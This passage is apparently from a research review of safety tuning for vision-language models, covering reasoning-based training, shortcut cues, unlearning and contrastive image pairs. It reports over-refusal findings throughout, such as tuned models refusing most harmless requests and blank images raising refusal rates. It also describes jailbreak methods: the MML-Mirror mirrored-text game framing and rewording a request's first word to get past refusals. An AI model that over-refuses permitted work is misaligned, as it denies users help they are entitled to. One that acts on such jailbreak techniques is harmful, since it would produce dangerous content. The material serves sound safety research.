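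Training a model to refuse partway through an answer should help less when the answer never states the danger. For example, the box coordinates that Qwen3-VL-8B gave in Shayegani and colleagues' tests are not alarming in themselves, so the model has little more evidence of danger partway through the answer than at the start. One-word answers also leave almost no room to switch to a refusal. Because visual instruction tuning tends to weaken refusals learned from text, developers would probably have to apply DeRTa after the visual training, or mix the two.

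Over-refusal is the more serious risk. Multimodal models often have to describe harmful material for good reasons, such as when a moderator asks what makes a meme hateful. A harmless answer can contain much of the same text as a harmful one, so a model trained to break off after harmful text may also cut off the harmless answer. Training data for a multimodal DeRTa would therefore need complete, harmless answers about alarming images as well as refusals, much as the text version needed its 200 borderline requests.

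## Does training a model to reason about risk help?

Training a model to reason about risk helps it handle requests that are dangerous only in combination with an image, and it causes fewer wrong refusals than training on bare refusals. In the most direct comparison, *SAFECOT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on the same unsafe requests and changed only the answers. The models trained on bare refusals wrongly refused between 79% and nearly 100% of the harmless requests in a new test. Those trained on answers with short reasons wrongly refused between 21% and 67%, but they also answered more of the unsafe requests. Studies of other methods report large safety gains with little loss of general ability, although most of them changed the training data as well as the reasoning.

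### Why is a learned refusal not enough?

Suppose a user sends a photograph and asks, "Can I leave my wet shirts on this overnight?" The answer is yes if the photograph shows a clothes rack, but if it shows an electric heater, the shirts could catch fire. Neither the heater nor the question is alarming on its own, so a model that has only learned to refuse certain words and pictures would miss the danger. A refusal would also be a poor answer, because the user needs a warning about the fire risk and a suggestion to use a rack.

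MSSBench tests whether a model can tell from an image if a question is safe to answer. Its chat section has 300 questions, each paired with one image that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. A model should help in the first case and warn in the second. Ding and colleagues found that the untuned InternVL2.5-8B responded correctly in 99.7% of the safe cases but only 3.0% of the unsafe ones. After post-hoc VLGuard tuning, the figures were 63.3% and 60.3%.

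The tuned model flagged 60.3% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 36.7% of safe ones. The difference, 23.7 points, measures how well the model uses the image to tell unsafe cases from safe ones. A model that ignored the images would score about 0, and the untuned model scored 2.7.

### Writing out the risk before the answer

The simplest design is SFT on answers that explain the risk first. Ding and colleagues built a dataset called MIS, in which each request comes with two images. For example, a picture of a camera and a picture of a bedroom can together imply secret filming. The training set has about 4,000 requests. A larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, wrote the answers in a fixed order. It described both images, explained the danger they created given the instruction, and then gave a safe response. In this format, the shirt question would come with one picture of the heater and one of the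 shirts, and the answer would identify both before mentioning fire.

The researchers added 500 ordinary samples and trained InternVL2.5-8B on the mixture. On the harder part of the MIS test set, where neither the text nor either image is harmful alone, the attack success rate fell from 84.5% to 0.2%. The wording of the training questions still revealed a dangerous intent, so the model had to apply what it learned to more neutral questions. But the test set, like VLSBench, has no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure whether the model gives unnecessary warnings.

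The average over five general benchmarks rose from 60.47 to 61.30. About two-thirds of that gain came from MuirBench, a test with multi-image questions. Without the 500 ordinary samples, the average was 60.53, almost the same as before tuning. The safety reasoning therefore preserved general ability but probably didn't improve it by itself.

In *DREAM* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model examines the picture and the text separately and lists every risk it finds, along with each risk's source, category and content. For the shirt question, an entry might give the image as the source and a hot surface as the risk. The teacher then uses the list to write an answer that explains the risks and still helps the user where possible. The student model learns to produce this answer without the list or the long prompt.

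A second stage uses preference training. The student writes several answers to each request, and the teacher gives each answer two scores, one for how many of the listed risks it addresses and one for its overall safety and usefulness. The answers with the highest and lowest totals become a preference pair for DPO. After each round of training, the updated student writes new answers, so the pairs reflect its current behavior.

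Liu and colleagues used DREAM to train LLaVA-1.5-7B and two InternVL2 models on requests from VLGuard. On the SIUO test, the share of answers that were both safe and effective rose from 10.8% to 28.7% for LLaVA and from 18.0% to 39.5% for InternVL2-26B. VLGuard tuning made InternVL2-26B safer than DREAM did, with 63.5% safe answers compared with 44.3%, but only 33.5% of its answers were both safe and effective, compared with 39.5% for DREAM.

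DREAM also changed LLaVA's general abilities very little. Scores rose by less than a point on MM-Vet and MMBench and fell by 0.6% on MME.

In an ablation with LLaVA, supervised fine-tuning alone raised the share of SIUO answers that were both safe and effective to 24.0%, achieving about three-quarters of the total gain. It also cut the share of effective answers from 82.6% to 70.7%, but the preference stage reversed most of that drop.

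### Rewarding correct judgments

SFT trains a model to copy a chain of reasoning, whether or not it is right. SafeGRPO (Rong et al.) instead lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards it for reaching correct conclusions. The model describes the image, labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and then answers.

The training data consists of about 3,000 image-text pairs, mainly from VLGuard and SPA-VL. GPT-5 scored the safety of each image, text and combination from 0 to 10. Rong and colleagues discarded pairs with scores from 4 to 6 or with low confidence, leaving examples with clear labels. GRPO then compares eight answers to each request, using the reward

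$$R = I_{\text{format}}\left(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behavior}}\right).$$

$I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model gives all the labels and the answer in the required order, and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. $R_{\text{behavior}}$ is 1 if the model labels the combination correctly and then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one.

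In the example of the shirts and the heater, the image and the text are each safe, but the combination is unsafe. A model that gives these labels and refuses gets a reward of 1. If it wrongly labels the heater itself as unsafe, it gets 0.875. If it labels the combination as safe, it gets 0.

The reward detects refusals by looking for keywords such as "sorry" or "unsafe", so a model that gives the right labels and replies, "No, hang them on a rack instead," earns only 0.5, although this is the better answer. The rules also check only the labels and not the explanation between them, so a correct label after a mistaken explanation earns full reward.

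Even so, the average safety score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on three jailbreak tests rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100. Refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests fell slightly, from 21% to 20%, and the average on five general benchmarks rose from 78.0 to 78.8. The 4B version also improved on all three measures. Removing either the label reward or the behavior reward made the 8B model less safe.

### Reviewing the first answer

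All three designs can fail if the model misjudges the request at the start. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with MML-Mirror, an attack that presents a harmful request as mirrored text in an image and frames the task as part of a video game. The request is hard to recognize, but the model's answer may be openly harmful. They therefore trained models to write a first answer, check it against a safety policy and then write a second answer, which is the only one sent to the user.

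The 5,000 training examples mix safety requests with general reasoning questions. GPT-5 drafted a policy for each category of harm, and people reviewed the policies. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then wrote a first answer to each request, a review of that answer and a revision. If the revision was still unsafe or wrong, the model tried again up to five times, and the researchers discarded examples that still failed.

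SFT on these examples includes the first answer in the loss. Where that answer is unsafe, the model learns to write it before correcting it, whereas DeRTa uses harmful text only as context. A GRPO stage then rewards safety in both answers:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 0.3\,R_s(a_1) + 1.0\,R_s(a_2),$$

where $R_s$ is 1 if a safety model judges the answer safe and 0 otherwise, $a_1$ is the first answer and $a_2$ the revision. For general questions, similar terms reward correct and helpful answers, and a refusal earns nothing.

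Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average share of safe answers on five tests rose from 42.8% to 87.7%, and its average score on four general benchmarks rose from 51.4 to 52.3. For the 32B version, the safety average rose from 44.8% to 83.2%, while the general average fell from 60.9 to 60.2.

Much of the safety comes from the review. Under MML-Mirror, fewer than 40% of the 7B model's first answers were safe, compared with over 90% of its revisions. Anyone who runs the model's weights could still read the first answers, so this protection depends on a developer hiding them from users.

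SIUO and MOSSBench allow a rough comparison of the four designs. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

| Method | Base model | SIUO, safety (%) | MOSSBench, harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIS | InternVL2.5-8B | 24.9 → 71.3 | 5.7 → 20.3 |
| DREAM | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.8 → 38.3 | 2.0 → 16.3 |
| SafeGRPO | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 86.5 → 94.3 | 21.0 → 20.0 |
| Think-Reflect-Revise | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.8 → 76.2 | – |

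The SafeGRPO figures on SIUO are average ratings rescaled to 100, while the others are shares of safe answers, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the choice of base model matters. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking already had a high safety rating and already reasoned before answering, even without SafeGRPO.

Models refused more harmless requests after tuning with MIS or DREAM, although the increase was much smaller than with VLGuard. LLaVA's refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests increased eightfold with DREAM, even though Liu and colleagues describe it as avoiding oversafety.

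### Asking when the intent is unclear

Better reasoning can't resolve an ambiguous question. Suppose the photograph shows both the heater and the rack, and the user again asks about leaving wet shirts "on this". The model has to guess which object the user means. If it guesses the rack when the user means the heater, it can reason carefully and still give a dangerous answer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, propose SAFE-PRO, which trains the model to ask the user what they mean.

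The training data came from 3,912 requests that were harmful only in combination with an image. The detail that showed what the user intended was removed from each request. GPT-4o then wrote a neutral question to recover that detail, and another model simulated two user replies, one harmless and one dangerous. The model being trained learns to complete the task after the harmless reply, and to refuse and explain the hazard after the dangerous one.

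At each step of its reasoning, the model calculates

$$u = 0.5\,H + 0.5\,R,$$

where $H$ measures how uncertain its predictions are and $R$ is a learned estimate of the risk, both between 0 and 1. It asks a question if $u$ is at least 0.65. With $H = 0.5$ and $R = 0.9$, for example, $u$ is 0.70 and the model asks. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a model can hesitate between two harmless phrasings.

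High risk alone doesn't make the model ask either. With $H = 0.2$ and $R = 1$, $u$ is only 0.60, so a model that confidently makes a dangerous assumption will not ask. Cai and colleagues themselves point out that models can make unsafe assumptions with little uncertainty, and the default threshold misses the clearest of these cases.

SAFE-PRO's training reward prioritizes safety over keeping the conversation short and penalizes unnecessary refusals. On Qwen2.5-VL, SAFE-PRO had an average safety score of 82.8, compared with 76.2 for SRPO, the team's earlier method for training safer reasoning. It also refused fewer harmless MOSSBench requests than SRPO (19.7% vs. 38.4%).

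Some of the drop in refusals may come from how MOSSBench scores responses that ask the user a question. Under the scoring instructions that Rong and colleagues reproduce, a request for confirmation counts as compliance. If Cai and colleagues used the same rule, a model that asked for confirmation instead of refusing would score better, even though it had not yet helped the user.

The method also depends on honest replies. A user who wants to cause harm can choose the harmless answer, so clarification is better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping deliberate misuse.

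### How much of the gain comes from reasoning?

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Ma and colleagues kept the requests and the base model the same and changed only the training answers. They used 2,030 unsafe image requests and as many ordinary ones, holding out a tenth of each for testing. One version of the answers contained only refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I can't help you". Another added a template that named the category of harm without describing the image. For the third, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision wrote a reason based on the image, the request and the category.

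The table shows results on MSSBench. Each cell gives the percentage of safe cases the model accepted, then the percentage of unsafe cases it refused.

| Base model | Untuned | Bare refusals | Template reasons | Model-written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 98.7 / 12.3 | 0.3 / 99.7 | 67.0 / 51.7 | 74.5 / 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.2 / 5.8 | 7.8 / 98.6 | 40.4 / 79.4 | 78.6 / 46.8 |
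| SmolVLM | 95.5 / 9.5 | 1.7 / 99.0 | 45.1 / 75.5 | 67.5 / 47.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.9 / 6.3 | 20.6 / 87.0 | 33.5 / 80.7 | 78.6 / 40.2 |

Training with reasons helped the models distinguish safe from unsafe cases on MSSBench. Averaged over the four models, overall accuracy was 51.8% with bare refusals, 59.2% with template reasons and 62.5% with model-written reasons. The models trained on bare refusals refused almost everything on MSSBench. They did not do this on test requests like those used in training, where the Llama version refused every unsafe request and accepted 98.4% of the ordinary ones.

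But about two-thirds of that gain came from templates that contain nothing specific to the image except the category of harm. Compared with templates, model-written reasons made all four models accept more safe cases, but three of the four also refused far fewer unsafe ones. For these three, the more detailed reasons mostly made them less cautious.

The amount of safety data mattered about as much. When Ma and colleagues cut the unsafe requests in the Llama template run from 2,030 to 100, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.7%, nearly the level of the full run with model-written reasons. Reasoning may help partly by limiting the damage from training on too many refusals, and using fewer refusals has a similar effect.

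Ding and colleagues' ablations with InternVL2.5-8B also separate the effect of the answers from that of the images. The difference column is again correct responses to unsafe cases minus errors on safe ones.

| Training data | MSSBench, safe cases | MSSBench, unsafe cases | Difference | SIUO, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| VLGuard, original answers | 63.3 | 60.3 | 23.7 | – |
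| VLGuard, reasons first | 88.3 | 35.4 | 23.8 | 64.2 |
| MIS, text only | 99.0 | 14.7 | 13.7 | 37.7 |
| MIS, answers opening with "I'm sorry" | 43.7 | 72.7 | 16.3 | 68.3 |
| MIS, reasons first | 87.7 | 40.0 | 27.7 | 71.3 |

With VLGuard's requests, putting the reasons first reduced correct warnings and false alarms by nearly the same amount, so the model distinguished the images no better than before. With MIS, beginning the answers with reasons instead of an apology raised the difference between correct warnings and false alarms from 16.3 to 27.7 points. The images mattered at least as much, since the text-only version reached only 13.7 points.

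On SIUO, most of the improvement doesn't depend on how the answers begin. The version trained on answers that GPT-4o had rewritten to open with "I'm sorry" gave 68.3% safe answers, only 3 points fewer than the full method. The rewritten answers may still have included reasons after the apology, so the ablation tests where the reasoning appears more than whether it is present. VLGuard's original refusals also include reasons, which suggests that reasons help more before the decision than after it.

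Some of the false alarms in the table are harmless. The MIS model was shown a photograph of a young child on a tennis court and asked how to improve a tennis grip. It gave useful tips and added advice about protective gear, but MSSBench counted the answer as wrong because it contained a warning. The same tendency to add warnings may partly explain the better scores for unsafe cases.

The other designs have weaker controls. All versions in the SafeGRPO ablation reason before they answer, so the ablation compares rewards and doesn't show what reasoning adds. After DREAM training on 30,000 SPA-VL samples, 38.3% of LLaVA's answers on SIUO were safe and effective, compared with 24.6% after ordinary DPO on the same amount of data. But DREAM also replaced the preference pairs with answers from the model itself. Training on a model's own answers had made text-only models safer in some of Wang and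 colleagues' tests, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

The closest control for Think-Reflect-Revise is SafeWork-R1-7B, a model that reasons about safety once before answering. Weng and colleagues used its reinforcement learning data and safety reward model. The two models were about equally safe on SIUO (76.2% and 77.4%) and MSSBench (65.6% and 65.1%), but under MML-Mirror, Think-Reflect-Revise had a safety rate of 97.0% and SafeWork-R1-7B had 12.5%. Reviewing the answer seems to help against disguised requests, with no clear benefit for harmless-looking combinations such as the shirts and the heater. However, the models also had different supervised training, and most of the resistance to MML-Mirror came from SFT on the reviewed answers, which reached 90.5% without any reinforcement learning.

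### Can reasoning weaken safety?

Reasoning can also make a model less safe. *Think in Safety* (2025) describes a collapse of safety alignment in multimodal reasoning models. Rong and colleagues, who cite that paper, explain that a model that reasons without constraints may produce unsafe or misleading reasons, which then shape its answer.

Ding and colleagues tested whether prompting a model to reason helps without any training. Adding an instruction to think step by step to requests from the easier part of the MIS test set raised the attack success rate for Qwen2-VL-7B from 90.0% to 95.9%. If a model doesn't recognize the danger, reasoning may only make its harmful answer more detailed. An instruction to check for safety before answering lowered the rate to 70.6%, while SFT on MIS lowered it to 1.7%.

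*Think in Safety* also offers a remedy, a dataset of answers with long chains of reasoning about safety. Its effects varied widely between models in later tests. Weng and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the dataset raised the average share of safe answers from 42.8% to 56.2% and lowered the average score on general benchmarks by less than two points. Rong and colleagues found that training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on it raised refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests from 21% to 64% and cut the general benchmark average from 78.0 to 52.0. Training on reasoning written by another model may interfere with how a reasoning model already works.

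The final answers in the training data matter even when reasoning precedes them. Ding and colleagues added machine-written reasoning to VLGuard's original answers and trained MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a reasoning model, on the result. Its accuracy on MMStar fell from 69.8% to 49.1%, and it became worse at distinguishing safe from unsafe situations in MSSBench. When the model was trained on answers rewritten to explain the risk first, its MMStar accuracy was 66.5% and it distinguished the situations better than before tuning.

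### How much longer do the answers take?

The effect on response time depends on the design. MIS puts a few sentences of reasoning into the answer itself, and the tuned InternVL2.5-8B took 4.2 seconds per safe MSSBench request, up from 3.6 before tuning. On the harder MIS test requests, the time fell from 6.2 to 4.2 seconds. Multiple-choice questions took 0.27 seconds both before and after tuning.

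Reviewing a first answer takes more computation. Think-Reflect-Revise lengthened Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average response from 492 to 1,380 tokens on MML-Mirror and from 194 to 978 on FigStep, about three and five times as many. Weng and colleagues call the overhead moderate because their method uses roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as other reasoning-based safety methods, which also produce long responses. The user also waits longer for the first visible word, because the model must finish its first answer and the review before it starts the revision.

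## Do tuned models recognise harm or only surface cues?

Models tuned on safety data rely partly on surface cues, such as the first word of a request. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) changed the opening words of test requests. Before the change, a VLGuard-tuned LLaVA-7B refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Afterwards, it answered 55% of the harmful requests and refused 92% of the harmless ones.

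Researchers have tried two remedies, unlearning and contrastive pairs. Unlearning cut both failures to about 10%, but the model then gave mostly irrelevant replies to harmful requests, and text-only models trained in similar ways became sensitive to new cues. Contrastive pairs use the same text once with a safe image and once with an unsafe one, so the model can't infer the right answer from the wording alone. In a comparison of five datasets on three newer models, the dataset with contrastive pairs gave the highest average safety scores, with little loss of general ability.

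### How can a word stand in for harm?

If harmful requests in a safety dataset tend to be worded differently from harmless ones, a model can lower its SFT loss by learning the wording. Chen and colleagues call this link between wording and harm a spurious correlation, because the wording doesn't make a request dangerous.

Suppose a dataset has 500 harmless requests with normal answers and 500 harmful ones with refusals. These invented counts show how the requests begin.

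| First word | Answered normally | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| A common question word | 420 | 80 |
| One particular command verb | 0 | 150 |
| Anything else | 80 | 270 |

A model could answer every request that starts with the question word and refuse all the others. It would be right in 840 of 1,000 cases without using the rest of the request. It would fail whenever a harmful request started with the question word or a harmless one started with the command verb.

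VLGuard has a similar imbalance. Chen and colleagues found that one question word begins over 80% of its harmless requests, while one command verb occurs only in harmful ones. This is probably partly because GPT-4V, which wrote the data, wrote questions about pictures for the normal answers and often wrote instructions for the refusals.

### What happens when the first word changes?

Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, tuned on VLGuard with the mixed and post-hoc schemes. They wrote three versions of each harmful test request, all beginning with the question word, and counted the attack as successful if any of the three answers was unsafe. They rewrote each harmless request once, to begin with the command verb.

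The table shows the results for the 7B model, in percent. The last column is the average accuracy on four tests of ordinary visual questions, and the last two rows are the unlearning methods.

| Training | Harmful answered, original | Harmful answered, reworded | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, reworded | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 64.1 |
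| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 | 64.3 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 | 64.0 |
| Unlearning, NPO | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 | 63.3 |
| Unlearning, RMU | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 | 62.9 |

The 13B models and the LoRA versions failed in the same way. The rewording also worked on tests from other sources, raising the mixed model's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 0.60% to 48.81%.

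Three attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, and the untuned model's rate rose too. But even with a single rewrite, the mixed model answered 24.66% of the harmful requests. Paraphrases that didn't begin with the question word had almost no effect, so rewording alone doesn't explain the result. Replacing the question word with a blank made the model much more likely to refuse, while blanking out the command verb made it less likely. Adding noise, blur or color changes to the images made almost no difference, which suggests the cue is in the text.

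The 55% figure probably overstates the harm. Changing the first word means rephrasing the request, which can make it milder. The judge model also checked only whether an answer was relevant to the request, so it would have counted a relevant warning as unsafe. The results for harmless requests are more convincing because they depend only on counting refusals. In one case, the tuned model refused to name the type of drink in a picture when the request began with the command verb.

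Preference training can create such cues too. Chen and colleagues tested a LLaVA-7B model trained with PPO on 30,000 SPA-VL pairs and found that the question word had the opposite effect. When they rewrote harmless requests to begin with that word, refusals rose from about 39% to 79%. Most requests in SPA-VL begin with the word, including many harmful ones for which training favors a refusal. The word's effect on a model therefore depends on the training data.

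Rewriting the prompt once with an opening that is rare in SPA-VL raised the same model's attack success rate from about 12% to nearly 30%. That opening had no strong link to normal answers in the data, so the failure looks more like refusals not generalizing to unfamiliar wording.

### Replacing refusals with unlearning

Chen and colleagues argue that the refusals in the training data cause the problem by giving the model a fixed response to associate with particular words. They therefore replaced SFT on refusals with unlearning losses that use no refusals.

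They tested two methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes the model's predictions on unsafe data away from those of the original model. It uses the same bounded term as the Safe Unlearning variant described earlier, apart from a constant factor. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations by minimising

$$\left\| M_\theta(x) - c\,v \right\|^2,$$

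where $x$ is a harmful request joined to a harmful answer, $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations in layers 4 to 6, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ is a constant. Once the activations are close to $cv$, the later layers have little information about the request left to work with.

A second term keeps the activations for ordinary requests close to the original ones. The researchers also added SFT on harmless data, because applying the unlearning losses directly often destabilised training or made the model collapse.

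Both methods made the model much less sensitive to the first word but lowered its accuracy on ordinary visual questions by about one point. They also reduced over-refusal outside VLGuard. On harmless requests from SPA-VL's test set, the untuned LLaVA-7B refused 14.72%, the mixed VLGuard model 68.68% and the RMU model 18.11%.

The unlearned models often avoid giving harmful answers by producing irrelevant text instead of refusing. The mixed model refused 99.77% of the original harmful requests. The RMU model refused only 4.75% and gave irrelevant answers to 93.96%, while the NPO model did each about half the time. Under the judge's instructions, vague, badly written or nonsensical text counted as irrelevant. Such an answer doesn't help an attacker, but it also gives no warning to someone who has asked a dangerous question by accident.

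The RMU model rarely refuses even harmful requests, so its low over-refusal rate is expected. It could still have answered some harmless requests with irrelevant text, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. The visual question tests would show whether it does this in general, but few of their questions resemble harmful requests.

### Does unlearning remove the shortcut?

Unlearning seems to weaken the link between a request's opening words and refusal, but it can create other links. The training data is still divided into requests to unlearn and requests to preserve, and the first word still predicts the group. A model could therefore learn to disrupt its activations after certain words, much as it had learned to refuse after them. RMU may be less prone to this because its unsafe examples include the harmful answer, so the model can learn from more than the opening of the request.

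Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found such links in text-only models. They used several unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B. They then replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions from MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the unlearned texts. The correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 19.0% with RMU and by 27.8% and 50.9% with two versions of NPO.

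Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In their view, unlearning hides knowledge behind such triggers instead of erasing it. To fix this, they add random noise to the activations that training is meant to preserve on ordinary requests, which makes the model less sensitive to individual words. This recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU, and 18.5% and 60.9% for the two versions of NPO.

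The triggers in that study were words related to the unlearned subject, whereas Chen and colleagues changed opening words that have little to do with the subject. A multimodal model could pass the first-word test and still give poor answers to a harmless question about a weapon in a museum. Chen and colleagues counted refusals, not wrong answers, so their tests don't show whether this happens.

### An attached image can be a cue too

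The presence of a picture, not just the wording of a request, can also be a surface cue. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent the same text requests to released models with and without a blank white picture. The picture contains no information about the request, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

On 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the picture raised the refusal rate from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rate hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose by 28 to 32 percentage points for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. On plainly harmless requests, the refusal rate rose by at most two percentage points for three of the four commercial models.

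Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often when the attached picture was black instead of white. Some extra caution might be reasonable if people attach images more often to risky requests, but the picture's color shouldn't matter. Telling the three affected commercial models to ignore the picture removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals caused by attaching one.

The blank picture reduced the attack success rate by 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 5 or 6 points for two other models, but raised it from 48% to 81% for Pixtral-12B.

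Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine whether safety training caused these effects. Ding and colleagues found that VLGuard tuning made two models overly cautious about blank pictures, so safety training can cause them in at least some models.

### Making images that differ in one feature

Contrastive pairs are meant to make these cues useless. Both examples in a pair have the same text, and each has an image, so neither the wording nor the presence of an image predicts whether to refuse. The two images also need to be as similar as possible. If the dangerous ones were usually darker, for example, the model could learn to refuse dark pictures.

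Photographs that differ only in a dangerous detail are hard to find. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, make them by editing one image into another. Suppose a photograph shows a man holding a gun in front of a brick wall. The method has four steps:

1. It starts with an unsafe image, a written safety policy and an explanation of what makes the image unsafe, in this case the gun.
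2. A language model writes a short editing instruction that removes only the unsafe feature, such as replacing the gun with an umbrella.
3. An image-editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, carries out the instruction.
4. GPT-4o answers about five yes-or-no questions about the result. Some check that the edit worked ("Is he holding an umbrella?") and others that nothing else changed ("Is the wall made of brick?").

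The questions ask about visible details rather than safety, because the pairs are meant to test whether models can judge safety. The check removed 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest. The finished dataset has 1,510 pairs.

Helbling and colleagues then showed eight models the images one at a time with the relevant policy and asked whether each was safe. Gemma 3 4B did best, with 73.0% accuracy, and GPT-4o reached 63.1%. The most common error on a pair was to call both images safe. LLaVA-1.5 made more errors when its image encoder gave the two images in a pair similar features. Some failures may therefore start in the encoder, which safety tuning often leaves frozen.

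Adding the edited images to the training data of small image classifiers, with 2 to 32 examples per class, improved accuracy on unedited test images. A weakness of this training data is that the method edits only from unsafe to safe. Every edited image is therefore safe, and a model could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. The gain on unedited images suggests that the classifiers learned more than that.

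### Training on contrastive pairs

*ContraSafe-VL* applies the idea to requests that combine text and images. It contains 10,115 contrastive pairs, which make up nearly two-fifths of its examples. The model Qwen3-VL-235B wrote requests that are harmless as text but dangerous with a particular image, which avoids visual leakage. It also wrote safe requests that could become dangerous if the image were edited. The researchers then edited images from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe, so signs of editing appear in both the safe and unsafe examples. Three judge models voted on whether each half of a pair was safe, and the researchers kept the pair only if one half was judged safe and the other unsafe.

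To check that the images matter, the researchers had a model rate each request's safety from 1 to 5. The average was 3.840 for the text alone, 4.256 with the safe image and 2.510 with the unsafe one, a difference of 1.746 between the two images. In SPA-VL, adding the image raised the average by only 0.164.

These two numbers aren't directly comparable. The first is the gap between two images chosen because they lead to opposite labels, while the second is an average over a whole dataset, in which increases and decreases can cancel out. Averaged the same way, the images in the contrastive pairs lower the score by 0.457. The ratings show that the pairs work as intended, but not that images are irrelevant in SPA-VL.

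Training uses ordinary DPO on pairs of answers and adds a second loss that compares images. Let $y$ be the preferred answer to text $q$ with image $m$, and let $m'$ be the other image in the pair. With $\Delta$ again measuring how much the answer's log-probability has changed since training began, the added loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta(y \mid m, q) - \Delta(y \mid m', q)\right]\right).$$

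For example, suppose the question is "How do I make this at home?", with a pipe bomb as $m$, bread as $m'$ and a refusal as $y$. If training raises the refusal's log-probability by 3 for both images, the difference is 0 and the loss stays at 0.693. If it rises by 3 for the bomb and falls by 2 for the bread, the loss drops to 0.474 with $\beta = 0.1$. Refusing more often in general or reacting to a word in the question doesn't lower this loss, because either change affects the refusal's log-probability equally for both images.

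The researchers trained three models this way and compared the results with DPO on four other preference datasets, including SPA-VL and the data from Safe RLHF-V. All runs began with the same SFT on the new dataset. The table shows the average share of safe answers on eight tests and the average score on three general benchmarks.

| Model | Safety, untuned | Safety, best other dataset | Safety, contrastive | General, untuned | General, contrastive |
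|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.49 | 95.46 | 96.89 | 46.92 | 45.96 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.84 | 96.14 | 96.93 | 56.82 | 57.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.03 | 95.27 | 96.35 | 66.27 | 65.72 |

The average lead over the best other dataset is only about one point, but for all three models the lead was largest on VLSBench, at 2.7 to 4.2 points. The text in VLSBench doesn't reveal the danger, so learning to use the image should help most there. On JailbreakV, where the text often reveals the danger, another dataset did better for two of the three models.

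*ContraSafe-VL* also reports less over-refusal than with the other datasets on all three models. Qwen2-VL-7B refused an average of 6.26% of harmless requests from MOSSBench and VLSU, another image-text safety test. The rate was 8.86% with 20,000 training examples and fell as the researchers added more, while safety improved slightly.

An ablation on Qwen2-VL-7B suggests that the contrast between the paired images helps. The researchers replaced the second image in each pair with a random crop of the first, which kept the extra loss but removed the meaningful contrast. The balance between safety and over-refusal got worse, as it also did when they removed both the pairs and the extra loss.

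The safety scores are less certain. The untuned Qwen2-VL-7B scored 80.05% on VLSBench in this study but only 13.77% in Hu and colleagues' tests, which required a refusal or a suitable warning. This study's judge accepted any answer it considered harmless. It was also one of the three models that had voted on the training labels, so it may favor models trained on them. The main results measure safety and over-refusal on separate sets of requests, so they don't show how often a tuned model responds correctly to the same text with both a safe image and an unsafe one. MSSBench's paired images would test this directly.

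## What does safety tuning cost in capability and helpfulness?

Safety tuning can lower a model's scores on general tests, make it refuse harmless requests, and make its safe answers less useful. These costs can occur separately, so a study that measures only general ability may miss most of the damage. In a 2024 comparison by Lee and colleagues, the tuning scheme that nearly eliminated harmful answers left the model refusing 73.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Another scheme kept over-refusal near 20%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 44.8% of text-only attacks. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that rewarding useful safe answers instead of refusals made a model more helpful and no less safe overall. The paper describes no tests with images.

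### Why one test can miss the cost that another finds

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a blunt kitchen knife and asks how to sharpen it. If safety tuning has damaged the model's general ability, the model may mistake the type of blade and give the wrong advice. If tuning has made the model too cautious, it may refuse because the picture shows a knife, or give a safe but not very useful reply, saying only that knives are dangerous and the user should see a professional.

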